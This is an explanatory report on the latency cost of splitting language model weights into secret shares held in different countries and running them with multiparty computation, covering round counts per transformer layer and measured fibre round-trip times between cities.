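# The latency cost of running secret-shared AI models across distant countries

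## How model weights can be split between countries and still used

A trained language model is a long list of numbers called weights. The developer trains the model by adjusting the weights until it predicts a very large amount of text well. To answer a question, a computer combines the weights with numbers that represent the user's words, using multiplication and addition. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, or retrain it for other purposes, without paying for the original training. The American research organisation RAND wrote in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a thief would get the "crown jewels" of an AI company's work and could abuse them almost without restraint.

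Encryption protects weights on a disk, but a computer ordinarily has to decrypt them before it can use them. Anyone who controls that computer can then, in principle, read them, including the datacenter's operator, an intruder, or the government of the country where it is located. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes protecting weights in purpose-built sites with strict internal partitions and one-way data links. This design requires limited connectivity and fixed software, and each site is still in one country, under one government.

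In secret sharing, several organisations, called share holders, each store one random-looking piece of every weight, and no machine ever holds the readable weights. The holders run the model together using secure multiparty computation (MPC), a family of methods for calculating on the pieces without revealing them to one another. They must exchange messages many times for every word of the answer, and if they are on different continents, they can spend most of the running time waiting for messages.

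### Why the shares go to different countries

MPC protects the weights only if too few holders pool their shares to reconstruct them. Cryptographers call this the non-collusion assumption. *Silent Guardians* (2026) points out, for a simpler kind of model, that two servers can reconstruct the secret together but neither can do so alone. The protocol cannot stop them from colluding, so something outside it has to. *P²RAG* (2026), which describes a private document-search service for chatbots, repeats the usual reasons why parties might not collude from an older Microsoft statement: collusion may be physically infeasible, too costly, illegal, or against their business interests.

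Those reasons work better against companies than against governments. If all the servers are in one country, its government can order every company there to hand over its share, even if the companies are rivals. *Multi-Central Differential Privacy* (Steinke, 2020) suggests placing a datacenter and its management in each of several jurisdictions, so that anyone seeking lawful access to the raw data would presumably have to satisfy the laws of all of them. Steinke also warns that if the holders all belong to one organisation, its leadership can undo the separation, and that if they buy the same software or hardware, one compromised product can expose every share.

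European privacy regulators have accepted a version of the argument. The European Data Protection Board's *Recommendations 01/2020* (2021) deal with exports of personal data to countries whose authorities might demand access. Among the safeguards they regard as effective is splitting the data between processors in different jurisdictions, who may then compute on it with MPC. The conditions are strict:

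- No piece may identify a person, even in combination with what the authorities already know.
- The protocol must withstand participants who actively cheat.
- There must be no evidence of collaboration between the countries' authorities that would give them all the pieces.
- Neither country's authorities should have the power to reach the data in every jurisdiction.

The EDPB was writing about personal data, but the last two conditions also apply to weights. Two states that routinely share intelligence are a poor pair of hosts, as are two subsidiaries of a parent company that one court can command. Splitting also does not protect copies that already exist. If the developer keeps a full set of weights for further training, an attacker will target that set instead.

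The computation would run much faster if the holders were close together. *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* (Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting them in separate buildings on one city block, each with its own staff, joined by fibre that carries a signal between them in about a microsecond. The paper acknowledges that the buildings may share a political authority. This weakens the scheme for parties from different countries who distrust each other's governments, unless the site straddles a border.

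### Splitting a number, and adding without talking

The simplest kind of secret sharing is additive. For example, a developer can split a weight of 7 using arithmetic modulo 10, which keeps only the last digit of a sum. The developer draws a random digit, say 9, and sends it to the holder in country A. The holder in country B gets 7 − 9 = −2, which is 8 modulo 10 (−2 + 10). Adding the two shares gives 9 + 8 = 17, and the last digit is the original weight, 7.

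B cannot work out the weight from its 8 alone. The weight is 7 if A has 9, 8 if A has 0, 9 if A has 1, and so on through all ten digits, each equally likely. More computing power would not help, because B's share contains no information about the weight. For three or more holders, the developer draws every share but one at random and chooses the last to make the total correct. Any group missing even one share sees only random numbers. This also means that the model stops if a single holder disconnects, though other sharing schemes let a large enough subset carry on.

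The holders can add two secrets without sending each other any messages. If the value 2 is also shared, as 5 in country A and 7 in country B, then A adds its own shares, 9 + 5 = 14, and keeps the last digit, 4. B adds 8 + 7 = 15 and keeps 5. The new shares, 4 and 5, add up to 9, which is 7 + 2. Practical systems work the same way with a far larger modulus, so that results do not wrap around by accident. Liu and colleagues, for example, ran their secret-sharing test on 64-bit integers. Multiplying two shared values, however, requires the holders to exchange messages, and a language model multiplies in every layer.

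Each holder stores as many numbers as the model has weights, and all of them look random. Another approach is to split the model into readable slices. In *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), each participant runs a few layers in the clear, and the system keeps changing the weights so that slices collected at different times do not fit together.

The user's device can also split the prompt into shares, send one to each holder, and add up the shares of the answer that come back. Seo, Catak and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Inference*, built a system of this type, in which several organisations split their models among computing parties that see neither the weights nor the query. Most researchers in this field, however, aim to protect users' prompts, so readers have to check whether each result also applies to hidden weights. *ROSETTA* (2026), for instance, hides the weights from the customer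 but not from the server that runs them. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) encrypts the prompt with fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), which lets one computer calculate on encrypted values without communicating with other computers, but the server holds the weights unencrypted.

### Rounds, tokens and preparation

A round is a step in which the holders must exchange messages before any of them can continue. *A Performance and Resource Consumption Assessment of Secure Multiparty Computation* (2018) adopts the standard theoretical model, in which each party does any amount of local computation, sends a message to each of the others, and reads everything they sent. The run alternates between computing and waiting, and the slowest pair of machines determines how long each wait lasts. Adding a distant holder to two that are close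 together therefore slows every round in which the distant holder takes part.

The number of rounds depends much more on the length of the chains of dependent steps than on the total number of steps. A thousand independent multiplications can share a round, but they take a thousand rounds if each one needs the result of the one before.

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage, called prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one pass, and the messages for all the prompt's tokens can travel together. In the second stage, called decoding, the model produces the answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the one before it, so the holders must repeat the full sequence of rounds for every token. A 500-token answer therefore requires about 500 sequences, one after another. Prefill moves more data per pass, but its rounds happen only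 once per answer.

Some of the work can happen before the query arrives. *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) separates an offline phase, in which the parties prepare random values and keys, from an online phase that begins with the query. Many papers report only the online time. That is fair for a service with quiet hours in which to prepare, but the parties can use each value or key only once, so a busy service runs out. In one simulation from *Beyond Latency*, a small image classifier dropped from about 6 queries per second to 0.4 once the prepared keys were gone.

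Speed also depends on what kinds of cheating a protocol guards against. Most fast protocols assume semi-honest parties, who follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they see. Xue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*, argue that the easiest components to subvert in practice are the operating system, the GPU software and the network software around the protocol. An attacker there can add errors to a server's shares, which distorts results and can leak secrets. Their defence, which relies on a trusted hardware module in each server, doubles the number of rounds and, in their model, makes a query 2.5 to 3.5 times slower on a local network. The extra rounds would add the most delay for holders on different continents. The EDPB asks for protection against active cheating, so semi-honest timings are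 probably optimistic for models split between countries.

### Where the time goes

A simple sum gives a good first estimate of the cost:

**time ≈ rounds × delay per round + data volume ÷ bandwidth + local computation**

Liu and colleagues count the delay per round in MPC based on secret sharing as one full round-trip time (RTT), the time for a message to reach another site and a reply to return. If both holders send at the same time, the wait can be closer to a one-way trip, so counting a full RTT may overstate the delay of some protocols by up to a factor of two. *HD-cos Networks* (2021), which proposes neural networks suited to MPC, likewise lists the number of rounds and the network latency as communication factors, along with the bytes sent.

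An invented example shows how the balance between network delay, data transfer and computing can shift. Suppose that one token for one user takes 500 rounds, 0.1 GB of messages and 0.2 seconds of computing, over a link that carries 1 GB per second. Each round adds a delay of 0.1 milliseconds if the holders share a building and 100 milliseconds if they are far apart. The holders can also process many queries in one pass, and the number of queries is the batch size. A batch of 1,000 still takes 500 rounds, because the messages for all the queries travel together, but the data grows a thousandfold. Computing time grows only a hundredfold in this example, because GPUs handle large batches more efficiently.

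| Case | Rounds × delay | Data ÷ bandwidth | Computation | Total per pass | Tokens per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 query, same building | 0.05 s | 0.1 s | 0.2 s | 0.35 s | about 10,300 |
| 1 query, distant sites | 50 s | 0.1 s | 0.2 s | 50.3 s | about 72 |
| 1,000 queries, same building | 0.05 s | 100 s | 20 s | 120 s | about 30,000 |
| 1,000 queries, distant sites | 50 s | 100 s | 20 s | 170 s | about 21,000 |

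When the holders of the weights are in one building, computation takes the largest share of the time for a single query. If they are far apart, the query becomes latency-bound, meaning that nearly all the time is the number of communication rounds multiplied by the delay per round. A link with ten times the bandwidth would save less than a tenth of a second, while a protocol with half the rounds would save 25 seconds. With 1,000 queries, the run is bandwidth-bound because sending the data takes the most time, and the faster link would save 90 seconds.

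Published timings are therefore of little use without the network delay used in the test. Papers usually label their networks LAN (a local network inside a building or datacenter) or WAN (a wide-area network between distant sites), but "WAN" can refer to very different delays. *FuseFSS* (2026), a system for running language models under MPC, uses a WAN latency of 4 milliseconds, whereas Huang and colleagues use an RTT of 70 milliseconds. Over 1,000 rounds, these delays add up to 4 seconds and 70 seconds of waiting, respectively.

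### One user's wait and the system's output

Latency is how long one user waits for a token, and throughput is how many tokens the system produces per hour. Someone using a chat window cares mostly about latency, while a company sorting a million documents overnight can accept a long wait for each one if throughput is high enough.

In the invented example, distance makes a lone user wait 144 times as long for each token but cuts the output of the large batch by only about 30%. Batching doesn't shorten each user's wait, though. On the distant link, each user in the batch waits 170 seconds for the next token, more than three times as long as a lone user.

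Huang and colleagues found the same pattern for BERT-Base, a language model with 110 million weights that classifies text rather than writing it. They measured the computation, the number of rounds and the size of the messages on real hardware, and used these to calculate the network time. For the online phase of one common type of MPC, over 50 GB-per-second links, a single query took 5.2 seconds at an RTT of 0.02 milliseconds and 182 seconds at 70 milliseconds, which is 35 times as long. With queries in batches of 128, the same increase in RTT reduced throughput only from 0.49 to 0.29 queries per second. A batch at the higher RTT therefore takes about 440 seconds, so each user waits more than twice as long as for a single query, but the system answers about 50 times as many queries per second.

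## How long a message takes between distant countries

The speed of light in glass, which is lower than in empty space, sets a minimum round-trip time between two sites on a fibre network, and faster computers cannot reduce it. Real round trips take longer, sometimes several times longer, mostly because cables and traffic do not follow the shortest path.

### The physical floor

Light travels at 299,792 km per second in a vacuum. Its speed in glass is that figure divided by the glass's refractive index. *Optical Wireless Satellite Networks versus Optical Fiber Terrestrial Networks* (Chaudhry and Yanikomeroglu, 2021) uses an index of 1.4675 for a fibre made by Corning, which gives 204,288 km per second, or about 4.9 microseconds per kilometre. Microsoft engineers measured 4.89 microseconds per kilometre on a 161 km link, according to *Real-Time, Fully-Loaded C-band, Low-Latency, Long-Haul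 Transmission over Hollow-Core Fiber* (Hong, Ali and colleagues, 2025).

The shortest path between two cities over the Earth's surface is an arc of a great circle, a circle whose centre is the centre of the Earth. The signal has to travel there and back, so:

**minimum RTT = 2 × great-circle distance ÷ speed of light in fibre**

This comes to roughly 1 millisecond for every 100 km between the sites.

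For example, lines from the Earth's centre to São Paulo and London meet at an angle of about 85.5 degrees, or 1.4917 radians. Multiplying by the Earth's radius of 6,378 km gives a distance of 9,514 km. Light in fibre covers this in 9,514 ÷ 204,288 = 0.0466 seconds, so the minimum RTT is about 93 milliseconds. A token that takes 500 rounds, as in the invented example above, would involve a minimum of about 47 seconds of waiting.

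No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart along the surface, so the minimum round-trip time over direct optical fiber never exceeds about 196 milliseconds. Several real links take longer than that.

### What real links achieve

Microsoft measures the RTT between regions of Azure, its cloud service, every minute and publishes the median. The table compares the medians for the 30 days to 29 June 2025 with the floor for each pair of regions. Distances are approximate.

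| Countries (sites) | Shortest path | Minimum RTT | Measured RTT | Measured ÷ minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany–Switzerland (Frankfurt–Zurich) | 305 km | 3 ms | 9 ms | 3.0 |
| Singapore–Malaysia (Singapore–Kuala Lumpur) | 310 km | 3 ms | 9 ms | 3.0 |
| UK–France (London–Paris) | 340 km | 3 ms | 11 ms | 3.3 |
| US–UK (Virginia–London) | 5,900 km | 58 ms | 79 ms | 1.4 |
| Sweden–South Korea (Gävle–Seoul) | 7,400 km | 72 ms | 262 ms | 3.6 |
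| Brazil–UK (São Paulo–London) | 9,510 km | 93 ms | 180 ms | 1.9 |
| South Africa–Australia (Johannesburg–Sydney) | 11,040 km | 108 ms | 382 ms | 3.5 |
| UK–Australia (London–Sydney) | 16,990 km | 166 ms | 247 ms | 1.5 |
| Brazil–Japan (São Paulo–Tokyo) | 18,530 km | 181 ms | 271 ms | 1.5 |

*Dissecting Latency in the Internet's Fiber Infrastructure* (Bozkurt, Aqeel and colleagues, 2018) quotes a common rule of thumb, which is to multiply the straight-line distance by 2.1 before dividing by the speed of light in fibre. The factor of 2.1 is a fair average for these pairs but would be badly wrong for some of them.

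Besides the time light spends in the fibre, a message takes time to get onto the link, pass through switches and routers, and wait in queues behind other traffic. On short routes, these delays and some bends in the cable's route can easily triple a minimum of 3 milliseconds, but they can't explain an extra 190 milliseconds between Sweden and South Korea. The fibre equipment adds very little. Hong and colleagues measured about 6 microseconds for their transceivers.

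Most of the excess on long routes must come from detours. Chaudhry and Yanikomeroglu note that submarine cables avoid earthquake zones and steep seabed, but the larger detours probably arise because no suitable cable joins the two places directly. In Microsoft's measurements, the RTT from Johannesburg to Azure's region in Marseille is 153 milliseconds, and from Marseille to Sydney it is 230. The sum, 383, is almost exactly the Johannesburg–Sydney figure, so traffic between those two cities was probably going through the Mediterranean. The shortest path from Sweden to South Korea runs over Russia, but the measured RTT is close to the sum for Sweden–Singapore (199) and Singapore–South Korea (65), which suggests that the traffic went through Singapore.

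Routes also change. A year earlier, Microsoft had measured only 270 milliseconds between Johannesburg and Sydney, which is about the sum of the legs to and from western India. A more sudden change appears in the monthly *IP Latency Statistics* from Verizon, an American telecoms company. The average RTT between Singapore and Sydney rose from 93 milliseconds in August 2026 to 169 in September and 176 in October, probably because a cable failed or traffic moved off it. For a token with 500 rounds, this would raise the wait from 46 to 88 seconds. Verizon's RTT between Argentina and the US, however, fell from 184 milliseconds in March 2026 to 117 in May, while the one between London and New York stayed at about 70 milliseconds throughout the year to October 2026.

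A service that depends on thousands of rounds per answer therefore needs a margin for rerouting, or a contract for a particular cable.

### Why long connections carry less data

Distance can also reduce how much data a connection carries, even if the cable has plenty of capacity. Most internet connections use TCP, a protocol in which the receiver confirms the data that arrives and the sender resends anything lost. The sender can have only a limited amount of unconfirmed data in transit, called the window. Once it has sent a full window, it must wait for a confirmation, so:

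**maximum data rate = window size ÷ RTT**

With a window of 32 MiB (about 34 million bytes), one connection could carry up to 3.7 GB per second between Frankfurt and Zurich, but only 136 MB per second between London and Sydney.

Lost packets reduce the rate further. TCP slows down after a loss and then speeds up again over many round trips, which takes longer on a long link. A textbook approximation for the classic version of TCP is:

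**data rate ≈ 1.22 × packet size ÷ (RTT × √loss rate)**

Verizon delivered 99.991% of its test packets between London and New York in October 2026, a loss rate of 0.009%. If ordinary data were lost at the same rate, a single classic TCP connection using 1,460-byte packets would carry only about 2.7 MB per second. The 0.1 GB of messages in the invented example would take 37 seconds to send. Newer versions of TCP recover from losses faster, so this estimate is pessimistic, but it shows why a poorly configured connection can be slow even on an excellent cable.

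The usual remedy is to open several connections in parallel. Each has its own window, and a lost packet slows only one of them, so the total rate can grow until the link is full. Kumar, Culler and Popa (2021) tried this in *MAGE* with garbled circuits, a type of MPC in which one party encrypts a circuit of logic gates and the other evaluates it. They put one party in Microsoft's cloud in Washington State and the other in Google's cloud, first in Oregon and then in Iowa. At first the delay and the limited bandwidth per connection slowed the computation, even though the RTT to Oregon was only about 11 milliseconds.

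Kumar and colleagues raised the maximum window to 32 MiB, ran more of the preparatory exchanges at the same time, and split the work across several connections. Two connections were enough to make the Oregon run nearly as fast as one inside a single cloud. The Iowa run was harder to speed up because each connection carried less data and their speeds varied, so parts of the computation had to wait for the slowest connection.

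Parallel connections help when there is a lot of data to send or when many exchanges can happen at once. Neither parallel connections nor extra bandwidth can shorten the delay from a chain of rounds in which each round must wait for the one before. Huang and colleagues modelled three networks with a round-trip time of 70 milliseconds and bandwidths of 70 MB, 1 GB and 50 GB per second. The data for the hypothetical single query would take 1.4 seconds to send on the slowest network and 0.002 seconds on the fastest, but its 500 rounds would take 35 seconds on all three.

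A delay of 70 milliseconds is realistic between London and New York. Between London and Sydney, it would be three and a half times as long. *FuseFSS* uses 4 milliseconds for its wide-area network, which would be about right between Frankfurt and Zurich if it is a one-way delay, but too short if it is a round-trip time.

### What could lower the floor

Hollow-core fibre guides light through a gas-filled channel, where it travels nearly as fast as in a vacuum. Hong and colleagues measured a delay of 3.35 microseconds per kilometre, 31% less than in ordinary fibre. They also sent signals 11,154 km by passing them repeatedly around a laboratory loop of about 360 km. Over that distance, hollow-core fibre saves more than 17 milliseconds each way. The data rate fell to 3.2 terabits (400 GB) per second at that distance, which is still far more than a single query needs.

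Light in a vacuum takes 3.34 microseconds to travel a kilometre, so even a fibre that carried light at that speed could cut the minimum round-trip time by only 32%. Between São Paulo and London, that time would fall from 93 to about 64 milliseconds.

Microsoft has used hollow-core fibre in several Azure regions since 2023 and is expanding production with the manufacturers Corning and Heraeus. In 2024 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced plans for another 15,000 km over two years, according to RCR Wireless News' *Hollow core fiber occasions a paradigm shift in testing*. That is less than the length of the shortest path from London to Sydney. Analysts at CRU Group think large-scale adoption is still years away because of costs and limited production, as Kendall (2026) reports in *Ten years to scale hollow-core fiber*.

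*When Less is More* (Tornatore, 2026) finds that upgrading only selected links to hollow-core fibre captures much of the benefit for several uses, such as running a region with fewer small datacenters. Two share holders on different continents would gain less from a partial upgrade, because they save time only on the upgraded stretches of their own route. If half the route is hollow-core, the saving is about 16%.

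Satellites in low orbit could also avoid some of the detours. Chaudhry and Yanikomeroglu simulated 1,584 satellites at an altitude of 550 km, based on the first phase of SpaceX's Starlink network, with laser links between them. They calculated the fastest path for every second of an hour. Compared with ideal fibre along the shortest path, the satellites reduced the average delay by 20% for New York–Dublin, 21% for São Paulo–London and 24% for Toronto–Sydney. The gain grows with distance because the trip up to orbit and back down becomes a smaller part of the journey.

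For São Paulo–London, this would mean an RTT of about 73 milliseconds, compared with the 180 that Microsoft measured over cables. The satellite figure is too low, though, because the simulation includes only the travel time of light and leaves out queues and processing. It also does not test how much data the laser links could carry. Satellites in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, are too slow for this purpose. Verizon's service in North America had an RTT of 667 milliseconds in October 2026.

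The most that a faster link could save depends on how indirect the current route is. A link that carried signals along the shortest path at the speed of light in a vacuum would cut the round-trip time (RTT) between Sweden and South Korea from 262 to 49 milliseconds, mostly by removing the detour. The route between Virginia and London is already fairly direct, so its RTT would fall only from 79 to 39 milliseconds, which is still more than four times the current RTT between Frankfurt and Zurich.

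### What this means for choosing countries

Choosing countries that are close together would save more time than any likely improvement in cables or satellites. At 500 rounds per token, the wait per token is 4.5 seconds for Frankfurt–Zurich, about 40 seconds for Virginia–London and 124 seconds for London–Sydney. Using Frankfurt and Zurich still divides the shares between two legal systems, because Germany and Switzerland have separate governments and courts, and Switzerland is outside the European Union.

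With three holders, the longest link determines the delay. Among Frankfurt, Zurich and Paris, the longest round-trip time is 17 milliseconds, which adds up to 8.5 seconds per token. Moving the Paris share to Virginia would raise this to about 48 seconds.

Messages between two countries can take much longer than the distance suggests. Israel and the United Arab Emirates are about 2,100 km apart, so a round trip must take at least 21 milliseconds, but Microsoft measured 141. That is close to the sum of the round-trip times from each country to Marseille, so the messages were probably going through France. Measuring the link before choosing sites is therefore safer than estimating latency from distance.

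Distant countries can still be close political allies. A developer who split a model between London and Sydney would face 27 times the delay of a Frankfurt–Zurich split, but the UK and Australia routinely share intelligence as members of the Five Eyes alliance, which also includes the US.

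## Where the communication rounds in a transformer come from

The examples above used a made-up figure of 500 rounds per token, which is too low for common protocols. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of similar layers. With two share holders and a common type of MPC, one layer takes about 180 rounds, and large models have dozens of layers. Matrix multiplications make up most of the computation when a model runs normally, but they account for only six of those rounds. Most of the others come from operations that are normally trivial, such as finding the largest number in a list.

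### What happens in one layer

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer updates the vectors using attention, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately.

For attention, the layer multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives a score for how relevant the other token is. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the layer uses them to take a weighted average of the values. It then multiplies the result by another weight matrix.

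The feed-forward network multiplies each vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as GELU or SiLU to every number in the result, and multiplies by another matrix. The layer also normalises the vectors once for attention and once for the feed-forward network, which keeps the numbers in a steady range.

The count below is for conversion-based sharing, in which the holders multiply matrices using additive shares, like those of the weight 7 in the earlier example, and convert numbers into shares of their individual bits to compare them. Function secret sharing, which relies on keys prepared in advance, needs fewer rounds.

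### Multiplying in one round

Two holders with shares of x and y cannot simply multiply their own shares, because the product xy also includes each holder's share of x times the other's share of y. The usual solution is a Beaver triple: three numbers a, b and c, where a and b are random and c = ab. The holders receive shares of all three before the query arrives. They then take these steps:

1. Each holder subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of y.
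2. The holders send each other the results and add them up, which reveals e = x − a and f = y − b.
3. Each holder computes its share of the product from the formula below.

**xy = (a + e)(b + f) = c + e·b + f·a + e·f**

Only step 2 needs messages, and both holders can send theirs at the same time, so a multiplication takes one round. Seeing e and f reveals nothing about x and y, because neither holder knows a or b.

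The table multiplies the two values from the earlier example, 7 and 2, again keeping only the last digit.

| Number | Country A's share | Country B's share | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| y | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| a | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| b | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| c = ab | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| e = x − a | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| f = y − b | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| xy | 7 | 7 | 4 |

In the last row, country A computes 9 + 3×8 + 6×1 + 3×6 = 57 and keeps the last digit, 7. Country B computes 5 + 3×8 + 6×3 = 47 and also keeps 7, leaving out e·f so that the total includes it only once. The shares add up to 14, whose last digit, 4, matches the last digit of 7 × 2.

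The holders can use each triple only once. If they masked two secrets with the same a, subtracting one revealed number from the other would give the difference between the secrets. *CrypTen* (Knott, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2021), a software framework for running neural networks under MPC, relies on a trusted third party to make the triples. That party knows a, so it could recover x by colluding with either holder. The holders can instead make the triples themselves, but this takes much more work in the offline phase.

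The formula relies only on multiplying out brackets, so it also works when x and y are matrices (Knott, Venkataraman and colleagues, *Supplemental Material for CRYPTEN*). Multiplying a vector of 4,096 numbers by a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix takes 16.8 million multiplications, all of which share one round. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026), a survey of 62 systems, also gives one online round for a matrix product.

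A layer therefore needs six rounds for its matrix products. The queries, keys and values share one round because the holders can compute all three together. The attention scores and the weighted average take one round each, which *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) confirms for Beaver triples. The other three rounds are for the attention output matrix and the two feed-forward matrices.

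### Rescaling the product

MPC works with whole numbers, so the holders multiply every value by a scaling factor, typically 2¹⁶ = 65,536, and round the result. A weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768. The product of two scaled values contains the factor twice, so the holders have to divide it by 65,536 to remove the extra factor, a step called truncation.

Two holders can truncate a number without exchanging messages if each divides their own share. The result is usually right to within a rounding error, but occasionally it is completely wrong because of how the shares wrap around the modulus. According to Knott and colleagues, the chance of this is the size of the scaled number divided by the modulus. With 64-bit shares, it is about 1 in 43 million for a product equal to 100. A large model truncates millions of numbers for every token, so errors could become a problem if many of its products were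 that large. *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) has the two parties exchange messages to truncate instead.

With three or more holders, wrapping is much more common, and CrypTen adds a round to correct for it, so a multiplication takes two rounds instead of one. In *SHAFT*, which describes a CrypTen-based system for running transformers, Kei and Chow warn that other researchers have found CrypTen's three-party truncation insecure. A developer who wanted to split a model between three countries would need a different protocol.

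### Comparing two numbers

To find out whether x is smaller than y, the holders compute shares of x − y and check whether x − y is negative. The sign is the top bit of x − y, but each holder has only a share, and the top bit of the sum of the shares depends on whether the lower bits produce a carry, just as the first digit of 47 + 56 depends on whether 7 + 6 is more than 9. So the holders secret-share the individual bits of their shares and do the addition on those shared bits. Combining two shared bits with AND is a multiplication and takes a round, while XOR is an addition and takes none.

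The naive method works from the lowest bit upwards, like addition on paper. Each carry depends on the one before, so the rounds grow in proportion to the number of bits. *Optimizing Secure Decision Tree Inference Outsourcing* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2021) replaced a circuit of this kind with a parallel one and cut the rounds for 64-bit numbers from 125 to 7.

The parallel circuit starts by finding out two things about every bit position: whether it creates a carry, and whether it would pass on a carry from below. This takes one round. The holders then merge neighbouring positions into blocks. A block creates a carry if its upper half creates one, or if its lower half creates one and its upper half passes it on. All the merges at one level happen in the same round, and each level halves the number of blocks, from 64 to 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. That is six more rounds, or log₂ 64. Converting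 the answer from a shared bit back to an additive share takes one more:

**rounds for a comparison of ℓ-bit numbers = log₂ ℓ + 2**

For 64 bits this is 8, the figure that Kei and Chow use. Seo and colleagues, who also built on CrypTen, say the number of rounds grows in proportion to ℓ. That describes the naive circuit, but CrypTen uses the parallel one.

*SecONNds* (2025) finds that the naive circuit, which combines the bits one after another, needs roughly half the data and computation of the parallel one, and suggests that developers switch between the two depending on their network. Holders on different continents would nearly always want the parallel circuit for a single query. Reducing the number of rounds below a logarithm is harder. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) describes an earlier protocol that did the central step of a comparison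 in one round, but other researchers later found that it leaked private information.

Comparisons also get slower with a third holder, because summing three shares takes two additions, one after the other. This roughly doubles the rounds spent on carries.

### Softmax

Softmax divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials:

**softmax(xᵢ) = e^(xᵢ − m) ÷ (e^(x₁ − m) + … + e^(xₙ − m))**

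Here m is the largest of the n scores. Subtracting it doesn't change the result, but it stops the exponentials from becoming too large for the number format.

The holders find the maximum with a tournament. They compare the scores in pairs, keep the larger of each pair, and repeat until one is left. A comparison takes 8 rounds and keeping the larger number takes one multiplication, so each level takes 9 rounds. With 128 scores there are seven levels, or 63 rounds. CrypTen takes about 80, partly because it first finds the position of the largest score and then uses that position to retrieve the value.

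For the exponential, CrypTen uses repeated squaring:

**eˣ ≈ (1 + x/256)²⁵⁶**

Squaring a number eight times raises it to the power of 256, so this takes 8 rounds. For x = −1, the result is 0.3672, and the true value is 0.3679.

Division is the slowest part after the maximum. The holders start with a guess y for 1/x and improve it repeatedly:

**new y = y × (2 − x·y)**

If x is 4 and the guess is 0.2, the next values are 0.24, 0.2496 and 0.249999. Each improvement takes two rounds, because the holders need x·y before they can do the second multiplication. CrypTen's initial guess uses an exponential. Kei and Chow count 28 rounds for the whole calculation, which would be 8 for the guess and 20 for ten improvements.

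In total, they count 116 rounds for CrypTen's softmax over 128 scores.

### Normalisation, GELU and SiLU

Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a vector from each of its numbers and divides by their standard deviation. The holders can compute the average locally. Squaring the differences takes one round, and finding one over the square root of the variance takes 18: eight for the exponential that gives an initial guess, and two for each of five improvements. A final multiplication brings the total to 20. The layer also multiplies each number by a secret weight, but the holders can do this in the same round as the squaring.

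GELU is close to zero for negative numbers and close to x for positive ones, with a smooth bend in between. Kei and Chow start from ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and takes 9 rounds for a comparison and a multiplication. They add a correction made of sine waves for numbers between −4 and 4. Checking whether a number is in that range takes another comparison, and the whole function takes 19 rounds. Two rival methods take 20 and 21 rounds with the same building blocks. With a wider range and more sine waves, the same approach works for SiLU, which Meta's LLaMA models use. LLaMA's feed-forward network also multiplies the result by a second set of numbers, which adds a round.

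### The total for a layer

Papers report rounds only selectively, as Das and colleagues note, so finding the total for a whole layer usually means adding up its parts. The table does this for two holders, 64-bit numbers and 128 tokens, mainly with Kei and Chow's figures.

| Step | Where the rounds come from | Rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries, keys and values | three matrix products at once | 1 |
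| Scores | matrix product | 1 |
| Softmax | maximum about 80, exponential 8, division 28 | 116 |
| Weighted average of values | matrix product | 1 |
| Output matrix | matrix product | 1 |
| Normalisation | squaring 1, inverse square root 18, multiplication 1 | 20 |
| Feed-forward network, first matrix | matrix product | 1 |
| GELU | ReLU 9, comparison 8, sine waves 1, multiplication 1 | 19 |
| Feed-forward network, second matrix | matrix product | 1 |
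| Normalisation | as above | 20 |
| **Total** | | **181** |

Softmax accounts for 64% of the rounds and the matrix products for 3%. The slowdown is similarly uneven even without a long-distance link. Wang, Suh and colleagues ran CrypTen on two machines in the same rack for *Characterizing and Improving MPC-based Private Inference for Transformer-based Models*. Matrix multiplication was 3.5 times slower than on a single ordinary GPU, softmax 465 times slower and ReLU 1,372 times slower.

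Researchers disagree about how much of this is due to the maximum. Wang and colleagues found that softmax ran seven to nine times faster without it. Since softmax took 40% of their running time, the maximum must have taken about a third of the total. Huang and colleagues put the maximum at less than 20% of the overhead for single queries and less than 10% for batches. They used an optimised version of CrypTen, which may explain much of the gap. On a slow link, the number of rounds matters more than either figure, and the maximum takes about 80 of the 181 rounds.

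### Depth matters, width does not

The number of rounds depends on the depth of the computation (its longest chain of dependent steps) and hardly at all on its width (how many operations can happen side by side). Knott and colleagues found that a text classifier needed the same number of rounds for any batch size. But they also found that with large batches of images, the parallel adder used up the GPU's memory, and CrypTen switched to another adder that needs less memory but more rounds.

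A language model therefore needs about as many rounds to produce one token as to read an entire prompt. The holders run the softmax for all the prompt's tokens in parallel during prefill and for only one token at a time during decoding, but the tournament has just as many levels in both cases. Summarising a long document in one sentence would therefore involve far less waiting than writing a long story from a short prompt.

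Layers also have to run one after another, since each works on the output of the layer before. A model with 12 layers needs 12 × 181 = 2,172 rounds per pass, which is reasonably close to the 2,500 or so that the BERT-Base timings from Huang and colleagues imply. A model with 80 layers would need 14,480 rounds, so the wait for each token would be about 130 seconds between Frankfurt and Zurich, and 19 minutes between Virginia and London.

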